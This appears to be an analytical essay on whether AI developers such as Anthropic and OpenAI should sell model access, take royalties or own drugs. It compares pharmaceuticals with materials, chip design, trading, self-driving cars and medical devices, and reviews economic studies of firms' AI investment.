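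Anthropic made its second purchase, Mithril Medicine, in July for an undisclosed price. Mithril had one full-time employee, its founder Cody Tranbarger, plus part-time advisers and funding from the investment firm Atlas Venture. It was developing a treatment for two rare inherited diseases, LAMA2-related congenital muscular dystrophy and α-dystroglycanopathy. Both break the connection between muscle cells and the tissue around them, which leaves the muscles weak and easily damaged. The treatment is a bispecific antibody, a protein that binds two different things, in this case the muscle cell and the surrounding tissue.

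凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026) describes the first results in mice with the LAMA2 disease. Mice on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated mice. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one on the highest dose. The survival result alone is weak evidence, because if the treated group also had eight mice, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the treatment's favour about one time in seven. The improvement in strength is more encouraging, but many treatments that work in mice fail in people.

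Mithril went from the idea to these results in less than 18 months. Eleven outside laboratories did the experiments, and Tranbarger chose the research direction and judged the findings. Claude tracked the projects, organised data, helped plan experiments, and drafted contracts and emails. So one person with an AI model can apparently do coordination that used to need a team, although this is little evidence of whether AI can invent a treatment. Anthropic now owns the programmes, and Tranbarger works there. Anthropic expects human trials to begin in late 2028 at the earliest. If they start then and follow the timings in Paul and colleagues' model, the drug would reach the market in late 2036, though trials for a rare, severe disease can be smaller and faster.

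### Six partners' results

In October, Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) announced the company's own drug programmes and results from six partners. 龙 gives the figures in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*.

| Partner | What it used Claude for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generate Biomedicines | Redesigning part of the genetic instructions for CAR-T, which reprogrammes a patient's immune cells to attack cancer | One design was about 70% shorter than the standard version, and cells made about ten times as many of the receptors that recognise tumours |
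| Divergence Labs | Designing antibodies that pull IgE, the molecule behind many allergic reactions, off immune cells | About 35,000 designs in a month; in early tests, 20 candidates removed IgE, three of them better than the standard drug |
| BigHat Biosciences | Improving existing drug candidates in an automated laboratory | About 1,010 variants tested in ten weeks; the best bound more than ten times as tightly |
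| Enveda | Checking manufacturing documents and drafting regulatory ones | Claude found all 11 problems that people had found in 1,061 pages, plus seven they had missed |
| The Column Group, an investment firm | Assessing drug targets for Pleiades, a company it is setting up | 45 pairs of targets and diseases assessed |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | Analysing plans for early trials and estimating their chances of success | A first analysis from one prompt, where people usually need days |

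Enveda's test is the easiest to judge because people had reviewed the same pages. Claude cut their review time from more than 25 hours to less than three, an important saving because the company's manufacturing chemists had spent up to 75% of their time on documents. But the test was small, with only 11 known problems, and somebody still has to check Claude's work when a missed error could delay a drug's approval.

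The laboratory results are harder to credit to Claude. BigHat was already using AI and robots to improve molecules, and the published figures include no comparison with what its scientists would have achieved alone. At one point the scientists and Claude reanalysed the raw data and changed what they were measuring. That change is more interesting than the number of variants, but harder to score. Generate's six scientists also took part throughout.

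Bristol Myers Squibb's project could be the most valuable, because choosing better trials would reduce the phase 2 failures that make drugs so expensive. So far, Anthropic has reported only that the analysis was quick. The two companies plan to extend the work in 2027, and it will take years of trial results to tell whether Claude's estimates were accurate.

Anthropic also chose which results to publish, and it published them a day after filing to sell shares on Nasdaq, according to Ellis-Taitt (2026) in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*. The first benefit of AI listed in the company's prospectus was the potential to discover cures. The results may all be accurate, but they are more likely to include successes than failed projects.

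### OpenAI

OpenAI has stayed closer to selling software. It has a model for biology and drug research, GPT-Rosalind, and agreements with Novo Nordisk, Eli Lilly, Moderna and Sanofi to use its technology to discover and develop drugs, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. It has also bought a stake in Chai Discovery, a specialist AI drug company.

OpenAI's purchase of Orchestra Bio took it further into drug research. Orchestra's platform coordinates drug programmes, which is roughly the work Tranbarger gave to Claude at Mithril. Much of this work involves passing samples, results and decisions from one group to another, and a delay at any point holds up everyone after it. OpenAI could sell this service to drug companies or use it to run its own programmes through outside laboratories, but the purchase does not commit it to either.

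In January 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote that licensing, intellectual-property agreements and payment by results could give the company a share of the value its models create. In February its chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of taking royalties on discoveries that the models help make. Such arrangements would tie OpenAI's income to the success of its customers' research without requiring it to own a drug.

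### Who profits from an invention?

*Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), by the economist David Teece, explains why many inventors earn little from their inventions. One of its examples is EMI, the British company that introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Hospitals needed training and repairs as well as a machine, and competitors such as General Electric were better at providing that support. EMI left the business about eight years after the launch.

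In Teece's explanation, who profits from an invention depends on how easily others can copy it and who owns the complementary assets, the other things needed to profit from it. An inventor whose work is hard to copy can hire factories and distributors and still keep a good share of the profit. Otherwise, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets that are hard to get. The owner of an ordinary factory has little bargaining power because the inventor can go to another one, but a trained sales force that has long known the right doctors is much harder to replace.

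Competitors produced models similar to AlphaFold 3 within months, so selling access to such a model might not stay profitable for long. A new molecule is much better protected because a patent can stop others from selling it for years. An AI developer therefore has a reason to use its model to find molecules and patent them, rather than only sell access to the model.

But a patented molecule still has to be tested, manufactured and sold. Merck has the staff, factories and sales force to turn one of Isomorphic's designs into a cancer medicine, and Isomorphic does not. Merck can also ask other specialists for designs, while Isomorphic has relatively few potential partners that can run large cancer trials and sell the resulting drug worldwide. Isomorphic plans to spend some of its new funding on its own clinical development, which would strengthen its bargaining position or let it keep some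 drugs for itself.

A company needs fewer of these assets to develop drugs for rare diseases. Trials enrol fewer patients, a few specialist clinics treat most people with the disease, and contract companies can run the trials and make the drug. American law also gives the first company to win approval for a rare-disease drug seven years without competition from the same drug for that disease, even without a patent. Rare diseases are therefore a sensible place for Anthropic to start, and it is also less likely to compete with its customers there.

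### What could an AI developer earn?

An AI developer can sell access to its models, take royalties, or own a drug. If a drug sells $600 million a year for ten years, about what Deloitte forecasts for the average drug at its peak, those sales are worth about $3.5 billion at launch, using the 11% annual discount rate in Paul and colleagues' model. This example assumes that half of that is left after the costs of making and selling the drug.

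The table compares what the developer would earn for each approved drug, valued at launch. It assumes a 5% royalty and access fees of $400,000 for every project the drug company starts, including failures, paid on average 11 years before launch. The owner pays all the research costs. The figures for access and royalties do not deduct the developer's computing costs.

| Type of drug | Selling access ($ million) | Taking a 5% royalty ($ million) | Owning the drug ($ million) |
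|---|---|---|---|
| Average drug | 30 | 180 | −10 |
| Average drug, if phase 2 success rises from 34% to 50% | 20 | 180 | 440 |
| Drug with sales of $2 billion a year | 30 | 590 | 4,110 |

The owner of an average drug roughly breaks even, and would lose money at today's higher research costs, while the royalty holder earns $180 million without paying for any trials. Owning is profitable only if the company can find unusually valuable drugs or fail less often than its competitors. A developer that believes its AI can do this has a reason to own drugs, because it would earn little extra from access fees if it were right. In the second row, the seller of access even earns less per approved drug because its customer needs fewer attempts.

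Developers that own their drug projects also take more risk than those that earn royalties on customers' projects. At the success rates in Paul and colleagues' model, a company with ten projects has a 66% chance of getting no approved drug. A developer with royalties on 100 customers' projects would have about a 2% chance of seeing none approved, and its customers would pay for the failures.

### How each choice affects customers

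A developer that only sells access to its models wants every drug company as a customer and has no stake in which one wins. It also gets paid for failed research, so its main reason to care about the quality of the results is that disappointed customers may leave. Competition between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google strengthens that incentive, as long as customers can tell which model is best.

Royalties give a developer an interest in a drug's success, but also a reason to favour some customers over others. Suppose two companies use the same model to develop asthma treatments, and one pays a flat fee while the other has promised 5% of sales. The developer earns more if the second company's drug succeeds, so the first company might wonder whether it is getting the same engineers and advice.

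It is also hard to decide which discoveries should earn a royalty. A chemist might use Claude to read papers, an OpenAI model to write code and Chai's software to design the molecule. If each supplier took 5% of sales, together they would collect 15%, or about $530 million for the average drug in the table. The drug's owner would only break even before paying these royalties, so it might not develop the drug at all. Each supplier would also need to see enough of the owner's records to know what its model had contributed, and drug companies have strong reasons to keep those records secret.

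Merck can accept paying royalties to Isomorphic because Isomorphic supplies specific molecules for one target. It would have much less reason to pay them on a general-purpose model that a competitor offers for a flat fee. Altman's idea might appeal more to start-ups that have a promising target but little money for computing. In the contracts that Merges and Lerner studied, smaller partners kept fewer control rights when their finances were weaker, which suggests the same.

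An AI developer that owns drugs has a reason to treat competing customers worse. Those customers may also worry about what their questions reveal, since even a list of the proteins a company is asking about could be useful to a competitor. Ya Libnan cites two people familiar with Anthropic's efforts who said the company faces this kind of trust problem. Its customers include Bristol Myers Squibb, Novo Nordisk and Roche's Genentech, which also compete with one another. The head of Novartis sits on Anthropic's board, which may reassure Novartis but do less to reassure its rivals.

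Anthropic aims to avoid competing with its customers by working on diseases they neglect. According to EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions*, drug companies may still come to see Anthropic as a threat, but it is far too early to draw sweeping conclusions. This separation from customers' work is useful but may not last, because methods developed for a rare disease can often be used for a common one. Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that AI could speed up the discovery of bispecific antibodies for conditions that have been too difficult to treat. Mithril uses a bispecific antibody for muscular dystrophy, and other companies sell bispecific antibodies as cancer drugs.

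Customers do not seem to have left so far. Novo Nordisk agreed to use Claude Science in September, three months after Anthropic said it would start its own drug programmes (Jensen, 2026, *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*). Novo had already signed with OpenAI in April, so it has another supplier if its relationship with Anthropic goes wrong. Bristol Myers Squibb began giving Claude to more than 30,000 employees in May and was the last of the six partners to join. This is some evidence against the worry that drug companies will avoid a supplier with its own drugs. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had a drug that competed with one of theirs.

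### Is it worth the trouble?

Sceptics can point out that Anthropic's first drug could reach patients in the mid-2030s, far too late to help pay the $70.7 billion of its computing commitments that fall due within a year. Kauderer-Abrams himself said in *Anthropic’s new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process* (Tech Brew, 2025) that it was too early to tell whether AI was speeding up drug discovery as people had hoped, because the first AI-designed drugs were only then entering early trials. The delays at Isomorphic suggest that it needed more than its excellent models and billions of dollars.

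Anthropic can argue that a programme is useful even if the drug fails. Kauderer-Abrams wants firsthand experience in biology, where answers usually have to come from experiments. A developer that owns an experiment can keep the data from failures, compare them with the model's predictions and use them in training. Anthropic says its work with partners has already taught it how Claude needs to improve. It could sell the improved model to all its customers, which could be worth far more than one drug for a rare disease.

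This is the strongest reason for a small programme, though it does not require Anthropic to own a drug. Anthropic could learn much of the same from partners such as BigHat and pay a contract laboratory for the remaining experiments. But partners may not let it train a model on their results, and they decide when to stop a project. Owning a few programmes gives Anthropic control over both decisions, at a small cost for a company spending $40 billion a year on computing.

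Profit is also a motive. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* describes drug discovery as part of Anthropic's plan to show its new shareholders that it can keep growing. People inside the company have other reasons. Dario Amodei's father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure. One source told Reuters that Anthropic wanted to make progress on neglected diseases before staff and the public lost faith that AI was worth its risks.

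Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova forecasts that an AI developer will buy a drug company outright in 2027, according to Ellis-Taitt. Teece's argument supports this forecast, since a drug company would bring trial expertise, factories, a sales force and decades of private data about compounds that failed. Anthropic can now pay with publicly traded shares, so it would not have to spend the cash it needs for computing.

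Anthropic's main difficulty in buying a large drug company would be keeping its other customers. If it bought one of the nine large drug companies that pay for Claude, the other eight would be buying research tools from a direct competitor, and OpenAI and Google would be eager to take their business. Anthropic would also have to manage thousands of people in work it has never done. Two companies it bought earlier had fewer than ten employees and one employee. It could instead hire contract companies for its first trials and learn whether its own drugs were any good before buying a large company.

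A small company with one or two drugs in trials is a more likely acquisition target. Buying one would give an AI developer experience with regulators and patients without threatening its largest customers, and it might still make Kliphuis's forecast come true, depending on what counts as a drug company. Ellis-Taitt thinks specialist AI companies will come under pressure first, which have little time to prove they offer something the AI developers cannot build or buy. At its $3.8 billion valuation, Chai would cost much less than Merck or Novartis, and the buyer would get a team that already does the work.

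## How do other industries compare with pharmaceuticals?

An AI developer that wants to sell drugs has to buy or build trial expertise, factories and a sales force. In some other industries it would need much less, and companies there take a bigger risk by renting their AI. Five features of an industry largely determine how valuable an in-house AI team is.

Industries differ in how quickly a team can check a result. If a test takes hours, the team can let a model try thousands of ideas and keep the ones that work, so even a mediocre model is useful. The team's main contribution is choosing what to test when each test takes years. Industries also differ in who owns the useful data. A company with records that nobody else has can train a model its rivals cannot buy, but if the data are public or belong to a supplier, renting a model makes more sense.

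Patents reduce the need for an in-house team, because a company can let outsiders work on a patented molecule without losing its exclusive rights. A company that relies on secrecy takes a risk whenever an outsider sees its work. Regulatory approval also makes AI skill less decisive, because it adds costs that a better model cannot remove and favours companies that already know how to deal with regulators.

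Finally, industries differ in whether the finished product needs the AI model to work. A pill contains no AI, so patients don't care which model helped design it. A self-driving car can't drive itself without a model, so a carmaker that buys one is largely selling its supplier's work.

| Industry | Time to check a result | Who holds the useful data | Main protection | Approval before sale | Model's part in the final product |
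|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | Weeks for binding, years for benefit to patients | Drug companies and public databases | Patents | Yes, after human trials | None |
| AI-enabled medical devices | Weeks or months, often on stored scans | Hospitals and device makers | Patents and secrecy | Yes, usually by comparison with an existing device | Large |
| Materials and chemicals | Days for a sample, years for durability and cost | Manufacturers, but much is missing | Patents, and secrecy about processes | Safety review of new chemicals | None |
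| Chip design | Hours or days in simulation, months for a real chip | Chip designers, factories and makers of design software | Secrecy and patents | No | None |
| Trading | Weeks to decades, depending on how often the strategy trades | Exchanges sell prices to everyone; firms keep their own trading records | Secrecy | No, but regulators can punish abuses | Almost total |
| Self-driving cars | Hours in simulation, hundreds of millions of miles for safety | Companies with cars on the road | Secrecy and patents | Yes in Europe; US carmakers certify their own cars, but some states require permits | Almost total |

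### Materials and chemicals

Materials research follows the same design-test-learn cycle as early drug research. A robot can mix and heat a powder in a day or so, but a material that passes laboratory tests often fails commercially because it costs too much, wears out or is hard to make in large quantities.

In materials science, AI has predicted far more new materials than laboratories have made. In 2023 Google DeepMind's program GNoME proposed 2.2 million new crystals and predicted that about 380,000 of them would be stable. At the same time, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Chemists at Princeton and University College London re-examined the data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials, largely because its automated analysis had mistaken known compounds for new ones.

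A more recent test had a similar result. Discovered Materials, a start-up that looks for chip materials, ran a benchmark that produced more than 500 computer-screened candidates. The program or person grading the recipes considered only one plausible enough to try in a laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026).

Periodic Labs is trying to fill the gap with its own experiments. Liam Fedus, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a former DeepMind researcher, founded the company, which came out of secrecy in September 2025. Its robots mix and heat powders in search of superconductors, magnets and heat shields, according to *Investing in Periodic Labs* by a16z, one of its investors. Maginative's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”* explains that the company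 wants to keep data that nobody else has, including the failures that scientists rarely publish. Drug companies value their records of abandoned compounds for the same reason.

Nvidia and Jeff Bezos were among the investors who provided the first $300 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). By May 2026 Forbes had reported a valuation of $7.5 billion, up from $1.3 billion less than eight months earlier, according to gentic.news. The increase reflects investors' hopes and is not evidence that the company has produced a new material.

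On 1 December 2026 Amazon announced a programme worth up to $100 million in which its researchers will use the AI and laboratory robots of Lila Sciences, a start-up. Amazon wants data-centre cooling that uses less energy, lower-carbon fuels for aircraft and heavy transport, coatings that seal packaging, and a way to fix the tiny material flaws that cause errors in quantum computers.

Amazon will count a material as a discovery only if it works in the real world, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Launches Discovery Labs With $100 Million Push to Find New Materials* (2026). A coolant, for instance, has to stay stable at the scale of a full data centre. This standard is much stricter than counting new crystals, and Amazon can apply it because it owns the data centres. A chemical company without a data-centre customer would have to find one before it could run the same test.

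Accounts differ on who will own the results. An Amazon executive said that Amazon would own all the discoveries and intellectual property, according to CFi.CN's *亚马逊1亿重注AI材料实验室 剑指低碳量子突破* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Bets Up to $100 Million on Lila Sciences' AI Labs*, cites Reuters as reporting that Amazon will hold them through a perpetual licence. If Amazon owns a new coolant, it can stop Lila from selling it to Microsoft. A perpetual licence would only guarantee that Amazon can keep using it, unless the licence is also exclusive.

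Amazon also plans to sell access to the system from the second half of 2027. Drugmakers and chemical, energy and materials companies could then rent much of what Amazon has, although not its data centres or packaging lines.

Publicly funded research may further narrow companies' leads over their competitors. In October 2026 the US Department of Energy announced a project on autonomous discovery in catalysis, the use of substances that speed up chemical reactions. The SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory will lead the project (SLAC, 2026), and any company could use the published results.

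Automated laboratories now run around the clock on work from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, but they still need students to repair them remotely, according to Sisson (2026) in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*.

### Chip design

Chip designers can evaluate their designs much faster than drug developers can. Their software uses simulation to check whether a design will calculate correctly and estimates its speed, size and power use. A company can therefore reject thousands of designs before it pays tens of millions of dollars to prepare a leading-edge chip for manufacturing and waits months for the first samples.

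Circuit design suits reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many options and learns from a score. Nvidia used it to design adders and similar arithmetic circuits. One adder was 25% smaller than an equally fast one from a leading commercial tool. Nvidia put nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits into its Hopper generation of chips, released in 2022. Training the program for one common size of adder took more than 32,000 chip-hours. At $3 an hour that is about $100,000, which is trivial for a company that sells millions of chips.

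Nvidia also had good reason to train a language model in-house. Chip companies keep their designs secret, so public models are trained on few of them. In 2023 Nvidia's researchers continued training Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on Nvidia's internal documents and code. They reported that the new model, ChipNeMo, beat OpenAI's GPT-4 at answering engineers' questions and writing scripts for design software. Nvidia ran this comparison itself, but on problems its engineers face.

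Secrecy makes such claims hard to check even when the test is quick. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that reinforcement learning could arrange the large blocks on a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human experts. Google used the method for its own AI chips. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that an older technique and a commercial tool from Cadence usually did better. Google replied that the group had used far less computing power and had not first trained the program on other chips. Google had trained its program on private chip designs, so outsiders could not repeat the original experiment exactly.

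Most chip companies license this kind of AI from the makers of their design software. Synopsys and Cadence, which dominate the market with Siemens, both sell programs that search automatically for better design settings. Synopsys said in early 2023 that customers had used its program, DSO.ai, on 100 chips that went to manufacturing. A small chip company can license it without hiring machine-learning researchers, but so can its competitors. An in-house team adds the most at companies such as Nvidia and Google, which have many past designs to learn from.

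In December 2025 Nvidia bought $2 billion of shares in Synopsys, one of these suppliers, so it now owns part of a company that sells design software to its rivals.

### Trading

A quantitative trading firm uses computers to predict prices and trade on the predictions. It has no factory to give it another advantage, and a competitor with the same predictions would soon trade away its profit. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) found that the returns from following 97 patterns academics had used to predict share returns were 58% lower after the patterns were published. Patents would be of little use to a trading firm, since it would have to describe its strategy to get one.

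Trading strategies can take years to test, even though prices arrive every second, because luck can hide whether a strategy works. Traders often use the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average yearly return above the interest on cash, divided by how much that return typically varies from year to year. A common test for luck multiplies the Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of years and requires a result of at least 2. A strategy with a ratio of 1 therefore needs four years of results, because 1 × √4 = 2, and one with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years. A very fast strategy that makes thousands of small trades a day might have a ratio of 4 and need only three months.

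Researchers can test trading strategies on old prices, but if they test too many, some worthless ones will pass by luck. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about five of every 100 worthless strategies will pass. AI agents that propose thousands of strategies will make this problem worse unless the firm uses a stricter threshold.

Trading firms nonetheless invest far more in computing, relative to their size, than drug companies do. By 2025 XTX Markets, a London firm with a few hundred employees, had more than 25,000 AI chips for research, about 25 times as many as LillyPod.

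In-house AI work can lead to a separate AI company, as it did at the Chinese fund High-Flyer. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund in the mid-2010s, and it came to rely on machine learning for its trading. By about 2021 it had built a cluster of roughly 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2023 Liang used High-Flyer's money, computers and experience to start DeepSeek, which became one of China's best-known AI developers.

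DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours, worth about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. High-Flyer had also bought its chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in late 2022, so a competitor could not easily have done the same afterwards. DeepSeek let anyone download V3's parameters, so Liang presumably did not think High-Flyer's profits depended on keeping the model from other funds.

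Strategies are hard to keep secret because employees can leave. In 2024 the trading firm Jane Street sued a rival, Millennium, and two traders who had moved there, alleging that they had taken a secret strategy. Court proceedings revealed that the strategy involved Indian options and had earned about $1 billion in 2023. The firms settled that December. In July 2025 India's market regulator accused Jane Street of manipulating a share index, temporarily barred it from trading and ordered it to set aside about $567 million. Jane Street denied the accusation. It had not needed anyone's approval for its strategy in advance, but outsiders had learned from the lawsuit which market to examine.

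### Self-driving cars

Carmakers can test driving software in simulation within hours, but showing that it is safe takes much longer because fatal accidents are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with that same death rate would have about a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance.

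Nonfatal injuries are more common than deaths, so companies can compare their cars with human drivers on injuries sooner. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. That was enough for a useful comparison of injuries, but less than half the distance RAND estimated was needed to compare deaths. Like a large clinical trial, this evidence is expensive to gather, and a newcomer with a better model would still need it.

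General Motors tried to develop driverless cars through its subsidiary Cruise. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California then suspended Cruise's driverless permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, nearly four times Deloitte's average cost of developing a drug. Drug companies survive failures of this size by spreading money over many projects, but Cruise was a single project.

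Volkswagen struggled even with more ordinary car software. Its software subsidiary, Cariad, lost about €2.4 billion in 2023. The next year Volkswagen agreed to invest up to $5.8 billion in Rivian, an American electric carmaker, and in a joint venture based on Rivian's software. Carmakers have strong reasons to own their software, but having an in-house software team does not guarantee a product.

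### A study of AI-enabled medical devices

Medical devices are the industry closest to pharmaceuticals, and the data on their use of AI are unusually good. Researchers often have to guess which companies use AI from job advertisements or patents, but a company needs FDA clearance to sell most AI-enabled devices in the United States. In *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry*, Shermatov, Robin and Geuna (2026) used these clearances to study whether working with outside researchers helps companies launch AI devices, and whether the devices make companies more productive.

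Shermatov and colleagues began with the FDA's list of 1,247 AI-enabled devices as of December 2025. About 94% reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, under which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This is much easier than getting a new drug approved. The study covers radiology, cardiovascular medicine and neurology, which account for over 90% of the devices. The researchers matched the 7,290 applicants in these fields to 5,652 companies in Orbis, a database of company accounts, and added the companies' American patents and more than a million scientific papers.

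A company's collaboration score is the average number of outside institutions on the AI papers it co-wrote in a given year. A company with three papers that average four outside institutions each scores 4, and a company with no AI papers scores zero.

Good companies may both collaborate more and launch more devices, which would make collaboration look useful even if it were not. The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects collaboration but has no other connection with device launches. If companies with more of it also launch more devices, collaboration is the likely reason. The calculation has three stages:

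1. Predict each company's collaboration from two instruments, its number of AI papers and its distance from the nearest city with strong AI research, along with its size, patents, country, industry and other characteristics.
2. Use the predicted collaboration to estimate the company's chance of launching an AI device. Its AI patents from two years earlier also enter here, as the instrument for the final stage.
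3. Use the predicted chance of a launch to estimate labour productivity (value added per employee) and profit margin.

One extra outside partner per paper raised the chance of a launch by 4.7 percentage points for companies with up to 500 employees and 2.8 points for larger ones. In a second statistical model, the effects were only 1.2 and 0.6 points. Overall, 4.8% of the yearly company records in the sample include a launch. Shermatov and colleagues suggest that small companies gain more because partners substitute for research they cannot do themselves. This is plausible, but the margins of error are wide enough that the difference between 4.7 and 2.8 points could easily be due to chance.

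In the third stage, a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of a launch was associated with about 0.8% higher productivity in small companies and 1.6% in the whole sample. The estimate for large companies was too uncertain to support a conclusion. Launches were associated with higher profit margins in some calculations, but not when Shermatov and colleagues estimated all three stages together. They suggest, but do not test, that competitors copy the devices and push prices down while the productivity gains remain. Start-ups were more likely than other companies to launch an AI device but had lower productivity.

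The instruments are not convincing. Distance from an AI research city had no detectable effect on collaboration, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the other instrument, the number of AI papers a company publishes. A company that hires more AI researchers will probably publish more papers and build more AI devices, whether or not it has outside partners. The same papers also determine the collaboration score, which is zero for a company that publishes none. This helps explain why the number of papers looks like such a strong instrument in the statistical tests.

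Another test checks whether the two instruments give consistent estimates. They do for small and large companies separately, but not for the whole sample (p = 0.016), and Shermatov and colleagues advise caution about the whole-sample results. Passing the test is weak reassurance when one instrument has almost no effect.

The problem is clearest in the results for different kinds of partner. An extra company partner appears to raise the chance of a launch by 35.5 percentage points, far more than an extra academic partner. Shermatov and colleagues think this may be because companies are more involved in getting devices approved and sold. But multiplying two of the study's estimates gives almost the same number for every kind of partner. The first column shows how many more partners per paper a company has when it has roughly 2.7 times as many AI papers, which is one step on the study's logarithmic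 scale.

| Partner | Extra partners per paper | Estimated effect of one partner (points) | Product of the two (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 1.046 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Healthcare | 0.362 | 15.5 | 5.6 |
| Company | 0.156 | 35.5 | 5.5 |
| Other | 0.535 | 10.5 | 5.6 |

The last column is just the effect of publishing more AI papers. The method divides that effect by the number of partners that come with those papers, so the rarest kind of partner automatically appears the most valuable. The study therefore provides no good evidence that company partners help more than university partners.

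The productivity results are also too large to take literally, since they imply that a company certain to launch a device would be about five times as productive as one certain not to. The productivity data cover only 433 companies, many of which appear only once, so Shermatov and colleagues could not compare each company with its own past. The study is good evidence that companies active in AI research launch more AI devices, but weak evidence that outside partners cause the launches or that the devices raise productivity.

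### Which industries are most like pharmaceuticals?

Materials and chemicals most resemble drug discovery, because the expensive failures in both come after the first laboratory tests. Companies can patent what they find, so they can rent models or laboratories without giving up the product. Their in-house teams are most useful for producing reliable data and choosing which candidates to test at large scale. The main difference is that a new alloy or coolant has to meet its buyer's requirements and perhaps pass a safety review, while a drug needs years of trials in people.

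Like drugs, medical devices need regulatory clearance and a sales force that hospitals trust. But the AI is often part of the device, so a manufacturer that rents it depends more on its supplier than a drug company does.

Chip designers also combine private data with licensed software, but they can check their work quickly and don't need a regulator's approval. AI can therefore spread faster through chip design than through drug development, and much of the benefit reaches every company that uses the same software.

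Trading differs most from pharmaceuticals because an AI developer would need money and access to exchanges to enter it, but no trials or factories. If a supplier's model could predict prices well, the supplier would have a strong reason to trade with it rather than sell it, so trading firms have the best case for building their own models. Software is also central to self-driving cars, but safety evidence and a fleet of cars protect the companies that already have them. Software companies may have the least protection, since AI developers already sell coding tools that compete with their customers' products.

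## Do firms that invest in AI pull ahead of their rivals?

Most industries have no equivalent of the FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices, so economists look for evidence of AI investment in job advertisements, CVs, patents, software records and surveys. These sources often differ on how many firms invest in AI and which ones.

### What counts as investing in AI?

Babina argues in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* (2026) that researchers can reach different conclusions just because their data measure different things. Some datasets track who invents AI, and others track who uses it. Some cover only firms that build their own systems, while others also include firms that buy them.

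| Source | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | AI staff a firm wants to hire | Rented tools, and staff the firm already has or trains |
| CVs | AI staff a firm employs | Rented tools, and staff who use AI without mentioning it |
| Patents | Inventions a firm makes public | Trade secrets and most everyday use of AI |
| Software installations | AI products on a firm's computers | How much anyone uses them, and for what |
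| Surveys | Whether managers report using AI | How much the firm uses it, and usually whether it matters |

Suppose two drug companies of the same size build the teams budgeted earlier, one with 10 people who use rented models and the other with 75 who adapt models to the company's own data. Measured by CVs, the second company looks more than seven times as committed to AI, even if the first is renting a stronger model. A survey would usually count both as AI users, as it would a café that uses a chatbot to write its menus. CVs and job advertisements come closest to identifying an in-house research team, but they also include AI staff who work on advertising or fraud detection.

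### Growth from 2010 to 2018

The best-known study of AI and company growth, *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024), covers the years before chatbots. To count AI workers at listed American companies, the researchers first checked how often job advertisements that mention a skill also mention AI or one of its main branches, such as machine learning. The figure was 90% for TensorFlow, a machine-learning program, and 0.3% for Microsoft Office. They then searched about 535 million CVs for the skills most closely tied to AI and calculated what share of each company's employees worked on it.

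Companies that increased this share grew faster than others in the same industry. An increase of one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between companies, was associated with 19.5% more sales, 18.1% more employees and a 22.3% higher market value over the eight years. These companies also registered more trademarks and product patents. Neither sales per worker nor total factor productivity (a firm's output relative to all the labour and capital it uses) rose, so AI seems to have made these companies bigger but not more efficient.

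Babina and colleagues found that companies that invested in AI had not been growing unusually fast beforehand, and that their growth picked up two or three years afterwards. This is evidence against the possibility that successful companies are simply the ones that can afford AI staff. The study also used companies' hiring links before 2010 with universities strong in AI research as an instrument. Companies with such links could recruit AI graduates more easily once demand took off, and they grew faster. This instrument is more convincing than those in the medical-device study because it strongly predicts AI hiring and dates from before most companies wanted AI staff. Still, a company that recruits from leading universities may have other advantages.

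Companies that were already large in 2010 gained far more from AI than small ones, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. Babina and colleagues think large companies benefit because they have more data. Li and colleagues found that AI workers also became concentrated at fewer employers in these years.

AI investment now seems to raise productivity as well. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, found that companies investing in AI had faster productivity growth in recent years, though not in the previous decade. Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, reports that from 2018 to 2024 a one-standard-deviation increase in the growth of a company's AI share was associated with 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker and 7.5 points more in total factor productivity, or about one extra point a year.

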